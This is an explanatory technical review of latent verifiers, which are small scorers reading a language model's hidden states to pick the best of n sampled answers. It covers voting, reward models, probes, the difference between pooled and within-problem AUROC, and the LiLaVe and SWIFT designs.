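# Latent-Space Verifiers for Best-of-n Selection and Their Reliability under Strong Selection Pressure

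## Best-of-n selection, verifiers and hidden states

A language model writes by sampling, so asking it the same question several times produces different answers, some better than others. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers, a second program called a verifier scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. Most verifiers are language models that read each finished answer in full. A latent verifier is a much smaller program that takes as input the numbers the first model computed internally while writing.

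In one problem from GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems, Travis packs 10,000 apples into boxes of fifty and sells each box for $35, making $7,000 in total. If a model writes eight solutions, three might reach 7,000, while four multiply 35 by the number of apples instead of the number of boxes and get 350,000, and one stops at the number of boxes and answers 200. A user who doesn't already know the answer needs some other way to choose among these solutions.

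### Ways of choosing

Write x for the problem, y₁ to yₙ for the candidates, and s(x, y) for the score that a verifier assigns to a candidate. The model that wrote the candidates is the generator. Best-of-n selection returns

ŷ = yₖ, where k = argmaxᵢ s(x, yᵢ),

which is to say, the candidate with the largest score. Nothing else about the scores matters. Adding ten to all of them changes nothing, and neither does shuffling every candidate below the top one.

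A selector can return a correct answer only if the generator produced one, so its accuracy cannot exceed the share of problems on which at least one of the n candidates is correct. Researchers call this ceiling oracle accuracy or pass@n. If each candidate for a problem is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the ceiling for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.3 and n = 8, for example, at least one candidate is correct about 94% of the time.

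Real verifiers fall well short of this. In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) tested a latent verifier on competition mathematics, with eight solutions per problem from Llama-3.1-8B. At least one of the eight was correct on 87.1% of the problems, but the verifier selected a correct one on only 56.8%. It therefore chose a wrong solution when a correct one was available on roughly three problems in ten.

Majority voting needs no verifier. It extracts the final answer from each candidate and returns the most common one, argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a], where aᵢ is the final answer of candidate i. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used this rule with forty samples per question to raise the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The rule works when correct solutions agree and wrong ones give different answers. In the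 apple problem, four wrong solutions agree on 350,000, which wins by four votes to three.

Voting can fail even when most samples are right. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) describes a question with four equally acceptable answers. The generator produces an acceptable answer 60% of the time, 15% for each of the four, and the same wrong answer the other 40%. The wrong answer is then the most common single answer, and drawing more samples makes it more likely to win the vote. Voting also needs answers that a program can match against one another, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so there is no obvious way to apply it to essays.

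Weighted majority voting combines the two ideas. It adds up the verifier's scores for each distinct answer and returns the answer with the largest total. Suppose the three correct apple solutions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the four that answer 350,000 score 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the one that answers 200 scores 0.1. The totals are 2.2 for 7,000 and 1.5 for 350,000, so the weighted vote and best-of-n both return the correct answer. If the solution that answers 200 scores 0.95 instead, the weighted vote still returns 7,000, but best-of-n returns 200. A wrong candidate that scores as highly as a correct one is a false positive, and a single false positive that outscores every correct candidate makes best-of-n return a wrong answer, whatever the other seven scores are.

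Wang and colleagues weighted each solution's vote by the probability the generator gave it, adjusted for length, and got 74.1% on the same test where plain voting got 74.4%. The generator had assigned nearly equal probabilities to all its solutions, right or wrong. They noted that this explains why others had trained a separate model to judge solutions.

### Verifiers and their labels

The standard recipe for training a verifier comes from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the OpenAI paper that also introduced GSM8K. They first trained a generator on GSM8K problems, stopping early so that its solutions stayed varied. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one correct or incorrect, and trained a second model to predict the mark from the problem and the solution. At test time, the generator produced 100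 new solutions and the verifier picked one. The improvement was about as large as they would have expected from making the generator thirty times bigger.

Much of the literature calls these models reward models, because their scores can also serve as rewards in training. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats the two names as equivalent and divides the models by what they score. An outcome reward model assigns one number to the whole solution. A process reward model assigns a number to each step, given the steps before it, and the user must then combine those numbers into one, for instance by taking the last. Step scores can show where a solution goes wrong, but the training data is hard to get because somebody has to decide whether each step is sound. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*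 (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes a common way to avoid this human labelling, in which a program has a model continue from the step several times and counts the step as correct if any continuation reaches the right final answer.

Outcome labels are much easier to produce, because a program can extract the final answer from each solution and compare it with an answer key. Most latent verifiers are trained on these labels. One weakness of this labelling method is that simple matching rules reject correct answers in an unexpected form, such as "120 minutes" where the key has "2 hours". Li and Zhu labelled about 255,000 solutions by rule, then gave a language model the ones the rules had not accepted, along with the answer key. This second pass changed 7,788 labels, about 3% of the total, and all but 138 of the changes turned "incorrect" into "correct".

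The other weakness, which is harder to repair, is that a solution can reach the right number through bad reasoning and still be labelled "correct". Cobbe and colleagues pointed this out at the start. Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, consider it rare in their mathematical data. It may well be rare there, because a wrong method seldom produces the right integer by luck, but a wrong method could easily produce the right answer to a yes-or-no question. A verifier trained on outcome labels learns to predict whether the final answer matches the key, which is a closer match to sound reasoning on some tasks than on others.

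### Hidden states and probes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a vector, or list of numbers, for that token position and outputs a new vector of the same length, called the hidden state at that layer and position. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a 300-token solution involves 9,600 hidden states, or about 39 million numbers. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to compute a probability for each possible next token, then samples one, and the user sees only the sampled tokens.

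A model's hidden states at each token depend entirely on the text up to that point. Running the same model over the finished text reproduces them, up to rounding, so a latent verifier gets no information that a rerun wouldn't also provide. It reuses the results of a large computation that the model already did while generating the text.

A probe is the simplest tool for extracting information from these vectors. It is a small classifier trained to predict labels from the hidden states of many labelled examples. The usual choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by its own weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Such a probe has 4,097 learned parameters. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, trained probes of this kind on 512 correct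 and 512 incorrect programs. A linear probe can only find information that a weighted sum can capture. Some latent verifiers are probes, and others are small networks with a few million parameters that process many hidden states at once.

### Measuring a scorer

The usual measure of a scorer is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5.

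For best-of-n, it matters whether the two candidates answer the same problem. Pooled AUROC draws them from the whole test set, so they usually answer different problems, while within-problem AUROC draws both from the same problem. The following example applies two scorers to four candidates, two for an easy problem and two for a hard one.

| Candidate | Correct? | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|
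| Easy problem, first | yes | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Easy problem, second | yes | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Hard problem, first | yes | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Hard problem, second | no | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Pooled AUROC** | | **0.83** | **0.33** |
| **Within-problem AUROC** | | **0.50** | **1.00** |

The one wrong candidate forms a correct–wrong pair with each of the three correct candidates. Scorer A ranks two of these pairs correctly and ties the third, because it has learned only that one problem is easy and the other hard. Scorer B ranks both pairs that span the two problems incorrectly, but ranks the pair within the hard problem correctly. A therefore has a much higher pooled AUROC. But best-of-n only compares solutions to the same problem, and the choice only matters on the hard problem, where A picks at random and B picks the correct solution.

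Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the relation as a formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × (within-problem AUROC) + (1 − λ) × (between-problem AUROC),

where λ is the fraction of correct–wrong pairs that come from the same problem. In the table λ is one third. In real test sets it is tiny. Different-question pairs made up 99% of the total in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), where one confidence measure scored 0.799 pooled and only 0.583 on pairs from the same question. A scorer that depends on the problem alone gets exactly 0.5 within problems, because all its comparisons there are ties, and it can still look excellent. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports a pooled AUROC of 0.945 for a predictor that had the difficulty of each task and no information about the attempt it was scoring.

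A high pooled AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a latent verifier can choose well among solutions to the same problem. Piotrowski and colleagues describe AUROC as directly related to best-of-n performance, but this is true only of its within-problem part. Campos and colleagues trained predictors on programs in one language, tested them on another, and reported pooled AUROC between 0.67 and 0.81 and within-problem AUROC between 0.58 and 0.64. They concluded that the predictors were better suited to flagging problems that need a proper check than to choosing among solutions to one problem.

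### What a latent verifier saves and what it needs

The main argument for latent verifiers is that they need less computation. A text verifier has to process every candidate again from the first token, and it is often as large as the generator, as it was by default in Cobbe and colleagues' work. With 100 candidates, that means 100 extra passes through a large model. A latent verifier skips these passes because its input, the generator's hidden states, already exists when the generator finishes a candidate. Li and Zhu's verifier has between 2 and 3.5 million parameters, against 7.6 billion for the largest text verifier in their comparison, and needs about five orders of magnitude less arithmetic per candidate.

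Piotrowski and colleagues found that a text verifier took nearly twenty minutes to score 1,319 GSM8K solutions on a high-end graphics processor, while their latent verifier took 3.4 seconds on a laptop with the hidden states already extracted. This speedup of about 350 times excludes the time spent generating the solutions. With generation included, they estimate an overall speedup of at most a factor of two when the generator and text verifier are of similar size, because generating each candidate takes as much computation as before. They also warn that extracting hidden states can slow generation considerably.

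Cobbe and colleagues found early on that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which suggests that verifiers need not be large. They guessed that the verifier often relies on fairly coarse heuristics to tell a given generator's good solutions from its bad ones. If they are right, verification can take less compute, but it may also be less reliable.

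A latent verifier also needs access to the generator's internals. The company that runs the model has this access, as does anyone who has downloaded its weights, but a customer who receives only text does not. Each new generator normally needs its own verifier, because the vectors differ in length from model to model (2,048 numbers in the smallest Qwen3 model that Li and Zhu tested, 5,120 in the largest), and even when the lengths match, the same position does not necessarily carry the same information. Training a verifier took Piotrowski and colleagues about fifteen minutes on an ordinary processor, but someone must first sample and label solutions from the new model.

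### The top of the ranking

If judging a candidate takes almost no compute, the natural next step is to judge more of them. When Cobbe and colleagues did this with their text verifier, accuracy rose up to about 400 sampled solutions per problem and then began to fall. They attributed the decline to the growing risk of finding solutions that fool the verifier.

AUROC does not detect this, even when computed within each problem, because it weighs all pairs equally, while best-of-n uses only the top candidate. For example, a verifier might score 100 solutions to one problem, 50 correct and 50 wrong, and rank 49 of the wrong ones below every correct one but the last wrong one above them all. Its within-problem AUROC is 0.98, yet best-of-100 returns a wrong answer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves a general result: as n grows, the chance that best-of-n succeeds on a problem approaches the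 share of correct candidates at the very top of the score range, whatever the verifier's average precision. The open question about latent verifiers is therefore whether one that ranks typical candidates well also selects well when it takes the highest-scoring of many.

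## What the correctness signal in hidden states is, and what it is not

Training tends to make a latent verifier's score track anything that predicts the label "correct". At least four properties do: whether the answer is right, how confident the generator was, how hard the question is, and how the solution looks on the surface. Any of them can produce a high AUROC on a test set of mixed problems, but how well the verifier chooses the top candidate in best-of-n selection depends heavily on which of them its score tracks.

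### Four properties that predict the label

In the apple problem, a score that tracks correctness ranks the three solutions that reach 7,000 highest, so best-of-8 returns the right answer. With a score that tracks confidence, best-of-8 returns the solution in which the generator had the most confidence, which could well be one of the four that reach 350,000, since the generator produced that wrong answer more often than the right one.

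A score that tracks the problem's difficulty is the same for all eight solutions, so best-of-8 picks one at random. If the score tracks style instead, best-of-8 picks the solution that looks most like the correct ones in the training data. If those correct solutions were mostly short, it may pick the one that stopped at 200.

Confidence carries some information about which answer is right. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* tested four measures of it on five models, using competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. All four are based on how strongly the generator favours its top choices for the next token. The two best measures had an average within-problem AUROC of 0.615, and the other two about 0.53. (The 0.615 weights every problem equally, while the 0.583 given earlier weights every pair equally.) Results also varied by model, with one of the best measures reaching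 0.674 for Qwen3-8B but only 0.529 for GPT-OSS-20B, which is close to random.

Style affects confidence scores too. All five models assigned higher confidence to digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation than to ordinary words, and higher confidence to the later pieces of a long word than to the first. A solution with more formulas and less prose can therefore have a higher average confidence whether or not it is right.

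Li and Zhu tested whether their latent verifier had learned only confidence or length. For each of 16 combinations of generator and dataset, they compared it with the best of several simple scores based on token probabilities, solution length and the number of steps. The verifier did better in 12 cases, tied in two and did worse in two. Its advantage was small, at most 2.4 percentage points, but the comparison favored the simple scores, because a user would have to choose one in advance and no single one did best everywhere.

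### From true statements to intermediate answers

Li and Zhu trace the idea of a correctness signal back to Kadavath and colleagues (2022), whose *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* found that models can predict whether they know the answer to a question. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, predicted whether a statement was true directly from the hidden states. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, showed that a probe can do this even when trained without true-or-false labels. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, reported that the representations of true and false statements differ linearly, so a simple probe can find the difference. Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that the signal in longer answers is concentrated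 at particular positions.

A probe that can tell true statements from false ones may not be able to rank eight attempts at one problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a task closer to that ranking in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. They studied reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning and often reach several intermediate answers before settling on one. A program split each chain at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and another language model extracted the intermediate answer from each piece and marked it right or wrong. The probe's task was to predict that mark from a single vector, the last layer's hidden state at the end of the piece.

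With an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model built on Llama, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH competition problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. Many of the best probes were linear. A probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.80 on MATH but only 0.56 on the logic puzzles. Probes did much worse on the ordinary Llama model, which had not been trained in long reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues also found some signal before the intermediate answer appeared. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece, 69% halfway and 79% at its best. About 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so always predicting "correct" would have been about 77% accurate. The rise in accuracy towards the end of the piece is therefore more informative than the levels themselves.

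Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the reasoning once an intermediate answer scored above 0.85. This saved about 24% of the tokens, and accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% without early stopping. A probe that only detected easy problems could have achieved part of this saving by stopping early on them. Bulut makes a similar objection to the main result. He predicts that the reported gaps would shrink substantially if they compared the probe with a predictor that uses only the question, and tested it on different answers to the same problem.

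### Why the earliest signal is mostly difficulty

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, ran a test before building their latent verifier, SWIFT. They took solutions that Llama-3.1-8B had written for 3,000 examples from MATH. For each layer, they averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of each solution, used principal component analysis to reduce the averages to the 50 directions along which the solutions varied most, and fitted a linear classifier to separate correct solutions from incorrect ones. On held-out solutions, the classifier was right about 80% of the time at every layer.

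The signal is real, because this generator solves slightly under half of such problems in one attempt, so guessing would be right only a little more than half the time. But the test mixes solutions to different problems, so a classifier could do well by telling easy problems from hard ones. The similar accuracy across layers also suggests this. In the lowest layers, a hidden state still mostly represents the current token, so its average over a solution roughly summarizes which words the solution contains. If that average works as well as those from higher layers, topic and wording probably account for much of the 80% accuracy.

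Piotrowski and colleagues mapped the signal in more detail by training a separate classifier for each combination of five layers and 64 token positions, the first 32 and the last 32 of each solution. The classifiers performed best near the end of the solution, and the choice of layer made little difference. They also did clearly better than chance at the very first tokens, most visibly on MATH, before the generator had begun working through the problem.

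This early signal probably reflects the question rather than the particular solution. After one generated token, the hidden state depends only on the question and a single word or part of a word. Two solutions to the same problem that begin with the same token have identical hidden states at that position, so a verifier that reads only that position can't distinguish them, even if one contains a mistake later on. But the whole question is already available, and a classifier can learn which questions the generator tends to get right. That would be enough to beat chance, because Piotrowski and colleagues pooled their AUROC across questions.

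Bulut tested this explanation on a public collection of 128 MATH problems with 256 solutions each. A probe on the hidden states at the fourth generated token had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong solutions to compare, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496, and the within-problem result was indistinguishable from chance at all ten positions he tried, up to token 512. The pooled AUROC fell to about 0.55 from token 32 onward, which suggests that the probe was detecting information about the question that weakened as the solution went on.

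Bulut also measured how well problem difficulty alone predicts correctness. He took 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and scored each by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. This score uses neither the text nor the hidden states of the solution being scored, yet its pooled AUROC was 0.873, well within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 reported for published probes.

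Early tokens sometimes carry some information about the individual attempt. Bulut found three problems on which a probe trained for that problem alone reached an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.92 from the fourth token. In two of them, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning. On average, though, even a probe trained to ignore differences between problems never exceeded an AUROC of 0.556.

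Features of a question other than its difficulty can also predict the correctness label. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a test set that combines easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training data ends. Almost every correct answer is then to an older question, so a probe can succeed by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The paper's remedy is to train a second classifier on features of the question alone, such as its length, topic and keywords, and to credit the hidden states only with the probe's improvement over that classifier.

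### Where information about the individual answer appears

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* found the same split between early and late tokens for confidence. Confidence over the first 1,000 tokens of a solution ranked questions by difficulty about as well as confidence ever does. Confidence over short openings was close to chance at telling right from wrong solutions to the same question, and the last part of the solution was the most useful for this. In four of the five models, the best place to measure confidence was the final answer, although the average AUROC there was only 0.633.

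Li and Zhu's verifier takes as input the hidden state at the end of each reasoning step. They measured its AUROC within problems, so differences in question difficulty could not raise the score. On GSM8K they found a correctness signal in many layers, usually strongest in the upper ones. The last layer did well but was not always the best. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, its within-problem AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.60, depending on the size of the generator. Piotrowski and colleagues reported 0.88 on the same benchmark, but they used a different generator and verifier and pooled answers across questions. Question difficulty probably accounts for much of that gap.

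Where in the text the hidden states came from mattered more when the generator deliberated at length. In thinking mode, Qwen3 models write a long deliberation and then a separate final answer segment. Li and Zhu trained one verifier on hidden states from the whole text and another on those from the final segment alone. On MATH-500, dropping the deliberation raised the within-problem AUROC from 0.672 to 0.884 with Qwen3-4B and from 0.669 to 0.736 with Qwen3-1.7B.

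Li and Zhu's explanation is that a hidden state in the middle of the deliberation may reflect a wrong idea that the model later corrects, while the final segment comes after these corrections. This seems plausible. However, the much better ranking raised best-of-8 accuracy with Qwen3-4B only from 86.3% to 87.0%. A selector can only change accuracy on problems where the eight candidates include both right and wrong answers, and there are few such problems when the generator is strong.

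### How much of the signal is also in the text

If hidden states contain information about an answer that its text does not, a latent verifier has an advantage that no text verifier can match. Li and Zhu appear to find such an advantage in an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, where they changed the verifier's input and kept its size similar.

| Verifier's input | Within-problem AUROC | Best-of-8 accuracy |
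|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last step, final layer | 0.691 | 86.1% |
| Hidden states at every step, final layer | 0.714 | 86.3% |
| Hidden state at the last step, top four layers | 0.715 | 86.3% |
| Hidden states at every step, top four layers | 0.724 | 86.9% |
| Text only | 0.519 | 82.2% |
| Text and hidden states, top four layers | 0.707 | 86.2% |

The differences among the hidden-state versions are too small to mean much. The verifier in the second row scored only 0.670 in another of Li and Zhu's experiments on the same generator and benchmark. The gap between hidden states and text is much larger, but it doesn't show that the text lacks the signal. The text-only verifier started from random weights and had to learn both language and arithmetic from solutions to 500 problems, while the hidden states came from a model that had already learned both from far more text. The generator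 can recompute those states from the text, so a capable enough model could extract the signal from the text too.

The gap is much smaller in experiments with stronger readers. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe on a 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.814, and a classifier that used only features of the text had 0.778. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised the classifier's AUROC by 0.037, so the probe captured some information that the text features did not.

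In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) probed the hidden states of a small model on synthetic logic questions, using only the first 48 tokens of solutions that had not stated an answer by then. In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong solution to the same question, the probe rated the right one higher 74% of the time. Difficulty can't explain this, since it is the same for both solutions. But a simple classifier based on word frequencies in the same 48 tokens did so 75% of the time, and a pretrained language model fine-tuned on them did so 72% of the time.

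Kirin then examined what the probe had learned, using a larger set of 237 pairs. In 78% of them, the wrong solution stated its answer sooner than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. It had mostly learned to detect solutions that were about to state an answer early, which works on this task but wouldn't help where wrong solutions take as long as right ones. On GSM8K, where timing hardly separated right from wrong, the probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly, which is consistent with chance. Kirin also stresses that these results don't show that the model itself uses the information. Whether it does becomes important when the score is a training signal.

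### Does a latent verifier share its generator's blind spots?

A latent verifier gets all its input from the generator it checks, so it may miss mistakes that the generator can't recognise. A confidently held misconception is the clearest test case. Suppose a car drives to a town at 60 km/h and returns by the same road at 40 km/h. Its average speed is 48 km/h, because it spends longer on the slower leg. A generator that has learned to average the two speeds will answer 50. Of eight solutions, six might give 50 with no sign of uncertainty, and two might give 48. The verifier might then miss the error in the six.

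1. The verifier's score depends only on the generator's hidden states.
2. What those hidden states reveal about correctness is the generator's own assessment of its work.
3. Under a misconception that assessment is favourable, so the hidden states behind "50" look like those behind a correct answer.
4. The misconception recurs from sample to sample, so drawing more candidates adds more wrong ones with high scores.

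If all four hold, the verifier fails on the same problems as the generator, and best-of-n returns 50 however many solutions the user draws. A text verifier built on a different model might not make the same mistake.

The claim about the verifier's input is true by design, but the claim that hidden states reveal only the generator's own assessment is much more doubtful. Hidden states also represent the content of the solution, including the step that averages the two speeds, and the verifier's training labels come from an answer key that doesn't contain this misconception. If the training set includes enough round-trip problems, the verifier can learn that this step leads to wrong answers, even when the generator is confident.

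Piotrowski and colleagues found that, on a set of simple linear equations, Llama 3.1 8B tended to be more confident in its last few tokens when it was wrong than when it was right. A verifier trained on its hidden states for such equations still reached an AUROC of 0.93, while one trained on MATH problems reached only 0.53 on the equations. So training labels from the same kind of problem can apparently make up for misplaced confidence, but labels from another kind may not. However, these figures pool different equations, so part of the 0.93 may come from recognising which equations are hard rather than which answers are correct.

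The same authors also used Llama's hidden states to score solutions written by Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, with a verifier trained on Llama's own solutions. On four of five benchmarks, its AUROC was within 0.02 of that of the verifier using Phi's hidden states, and on the fifth it was 0.04 higher. If the signal were mainly Phi's uncertainty about its own solutions, Llama's hidden states should have worked much worse. But the same questions may be hard for both models, and the models may also share some misconceptions, which this swap wouldn't expose.

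Whether the other two premises hold depends on the misconception. The hidden states behind a wrong answer may differ from those behind a right one, even if the generator is equally confident in both. A misconception does the most harm when it appears in nearly every candidate, because correct candidates are then rare as well as hard to recognise.

Another way to test a latent verifier for blind spots is to combine its scores with those of an outside model, which should help if the outside model doesn't make the same mistakes. Guo and colleagues combined SWIFT with text-based reward models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. In one method, they rescaled both scores to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them. In the other, they ranked the candidates by each score and picked the one whose worse rank was best, so a candidate had to do well on both. Accuracy improved on GSM8K and on AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice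 algebra problems, but not noticeably on MATH.

Guo and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of verifier catch different types of error, as we would expect if the blind-spot worry is correct. But averaging two imperfect scores can also help just by cancelling random noise, even if neither verifier has a systematic blind spot. The lack of improvement on MATH is not strong evidence against blind spots, because the text-based models performed much worse than SWIFT there and may have had little to add.

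Li and Zhu's result is compatible with Guo and colleagues', even though adding text to the hidden states slightly lowered the within-problem AUROC in Li and Zhu's experiment, from 0.724 to 0.707. The text part of their combined verifier was trained from scratch, like the text-only verifier that had barely beaten chance, so it had no outside knowledge with which to correct the generator. Guo and colleagues' text-based models were large pretrained language models.

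On this evidence, the worry is too strong as a general claim and most convincing for misconceptions that the verifier's training labels never exposed. Those labels are the only part of a latent verifier that comes from outside its generator, so any independence has to come from them. A direct test would collect problems on which the generator keeps giving the same wrong answer, exclude that kind of problem from the verifier's training set, and compare the latent verifier's within-problem AUROC with that of a text verifier built on a different model. The test would confirm the blind spot if the latent verifier ranked the wrong answers at or above the right ones and the text verifier did not.

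## Latent verifiers trained on a generator's own solutions

Most latent verifiers are trained much as Cobbe and colleagues trained their text verifier in 2021. The main difference is that the scorer takes hidden states as input, so it can be small.

1. Take problems with known answers and have the generator write several solutions to each.
2. Extract the final answer from each solution, and label the solution "correct" if it matches the answer key.
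3. Store the generator's hidden states at chosen layers and token positions.
4. Train a small scorer to predict the label from the stored states, leaving the generator unchanged.
5. At test time, have the generator write n solutions to a new problem, score the hidden states of each, and return the solution with the highest score.

The designs differ mostly in which hidden states they use and how they combine them into one score. For a 300-token solution from Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden states from every layer at every token take up about 80 megabytes at two bytes per number, while those from one layer at the end of each of ten reasoning steps take up about 80 kilobytes.

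### LiLaVe: decision trees on the last tokens

Piotrowski and colleagues call their verifier LiLaVe, for Lightweight Latent Verifier. It uses only the last 16 tokens of a solution, because the classifiers they had trained at single positions worked best near the end. For each of these tokens, it takes one vector from each of five of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers (the last, and the second, fourth, eighth and sixteenth from the end), giving 80 vectors per solution.

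Each vector becomes a separate training example, together with its layer, its position and the label of the solution it came from. The scorer is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests to individual numbers in the input, such as whether the 812th exceeds 0.3, and outputs a value based on the results. Boosting builds the trees one after another, fits each to the earlier trees' remaining errors, and adds up their outputs. For a new solution, the trees turn each of the 80 vectors into a probability that the solution is correct, and LiLaVe's score is the average of these probabilities. Averaging worked better than taking the lowest or the highest. On GSM8K the trees also did better than logistic regression and two small neural networks, although Piotrowski and colleagues tuned the networks only lightly.

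Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate LiLaVe for most benchmarks, each on about 5,000 solutions to 1,000 problems. They sampled these solutions at five temperatures from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at 0 the generator always writes its most probable next token. The temperature of the test solutions also mattered. On GSM8K, classifiers trained on temperature-0 solutions had an AUROC of 0.74 on other temperature-0 solutions and 0.87 on solutions sampled at 1.1. They suggest that more random sampling produces mistakes that are easier to detect. Two papers that sample at different temperatures can therefore report quite different AUROCs for equally good verifiers.

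The table below compares LiLaVe's AUROC with that of four alternatives on solutions by Llama 3.1 8B. For self-rating, Llama rated its confidence in its own answer from 1 to 10. The token-probability score adds up the log-probabilities of the last few tokens, with the number of tokens chosen for each benchmark to give the best result. Each of the two text verifiers is a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on more than 250,000 solutions. Mistral-7B generated the solutions for one, and DeepSeekMath generated them for the other.

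| Benchmark | LiLaVe | Self-rating | Token probabilities | Text verifier (Mistral data) | Text verifier (DeepSeek data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GSM-Symbolic (GSM8K problems rewritten from templates) | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| GSM-Symbolic-p2 (the same with two added clauses) | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Linear equations | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
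| MATH-500 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

LiLaVe clearly beats self-rating and token probabilities. It beats the better text verifier on two benchmarks and loses to it on three, a strong result given that LiLaVe was trained on about a fiftieth as many solutions. But LiLaVe had the advantage of being trained on Llama's own solutions to the same kinds of problem, while the text verifiers were trained on other generators' solutions.

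These are also pooled AUROCs, which can be high because a verifier detects which questions are hard. With larger numbers of samples, best-of-n selection with LiLaVe was less accurate than plain majority voting.

The method also needs a generator that produces both correct and incorrect solutions. LiLaVe's AUROC on MATH-500 fell to 0.53 when the generator was Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Gemma solved only about 5% of the problems, so the training set contained very few correct solutions. On the other four benchmarks, LiLaVe's AUROC with the same generator was between 0.83 and 0.86.

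Verifiers transferred unevenly between kinds of problem. A verifier trained on GSM8K scored 0.87 on the linear equations and 0.84 on MATH, close to verifiers trained on those benchmarks. But a verifier trained on MATH scored only 0.72 on GSM8K, so training on harder problems did not produce a more general verifier.

### SWIFT: a weighted average over every token

SWIFT, which Guo and colleagues first called ELHSR, uses every layer at every token but combines them with very simple arithmetic. For token t, let hₜ be the list of all its hidden states joined end to end. SWIFT computes two weighted sums of this list:

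g̃ₜ = w_g · hₜ + b_g

rₜ = w_r · hₜ + b_r

Here rₜ is the token's reward, which can be any positive or negative number. The other sum determines how much the token counts. A sigmoid function converts it to a gate between 0 and 1:

gₜ = σ(g̃ₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g̃ₜ))

The score of the whole solution is the average reward, weighted by the gates:

R = Σₜ gₜrₜ / max(Σₜ gₜ, ε)

The tiny constant ε only prevents division by zero. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all training solutions, where y is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one:

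L = −[y log σ(R) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(R))]

Suppose a solution to the apple problem had only three tokens, with these made-up values:

| Token | g̃ₜ | Gate gₜ | Reward rₜ | gₜ × rₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "makes" | −2 | 0.12 | −1 | −0.12 |
| "7,000" | 2 | 0.88 | 2 | 1.76 |
| "." | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| **Total** | | **1.50** | | **2.14** |

The score is R = 2.14 / 1.50 = 1.43. A plain average of the three rewards would be 0.67, but the gate almost removes the effect of "makes". Since σ(1.43) is 0.81, SWIFT gives this solution an 81% chance of being correct. The loss is 0.21 if the label is "correct" and 1.64 if it is "incorrect", so a confident mistake leads to a much larger correction in training.

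For Llama-3.1-8B, hₜ contains 33 vectors (32 layers and the initial token embedding) of 4,096 numbers each. SWIFT computes two weighted sums of these 135,168 numbers and adds a constant to each, which takes about 270,000 parameters. It processes each token separately and relies on the generator to relate tokens to one another, since each hidden state depends on all the text before it. Processing tokens separately also makes SWIFT easy to run during generation, because a program can add each token's contribution to two running totals and then discard that token's hidden states.

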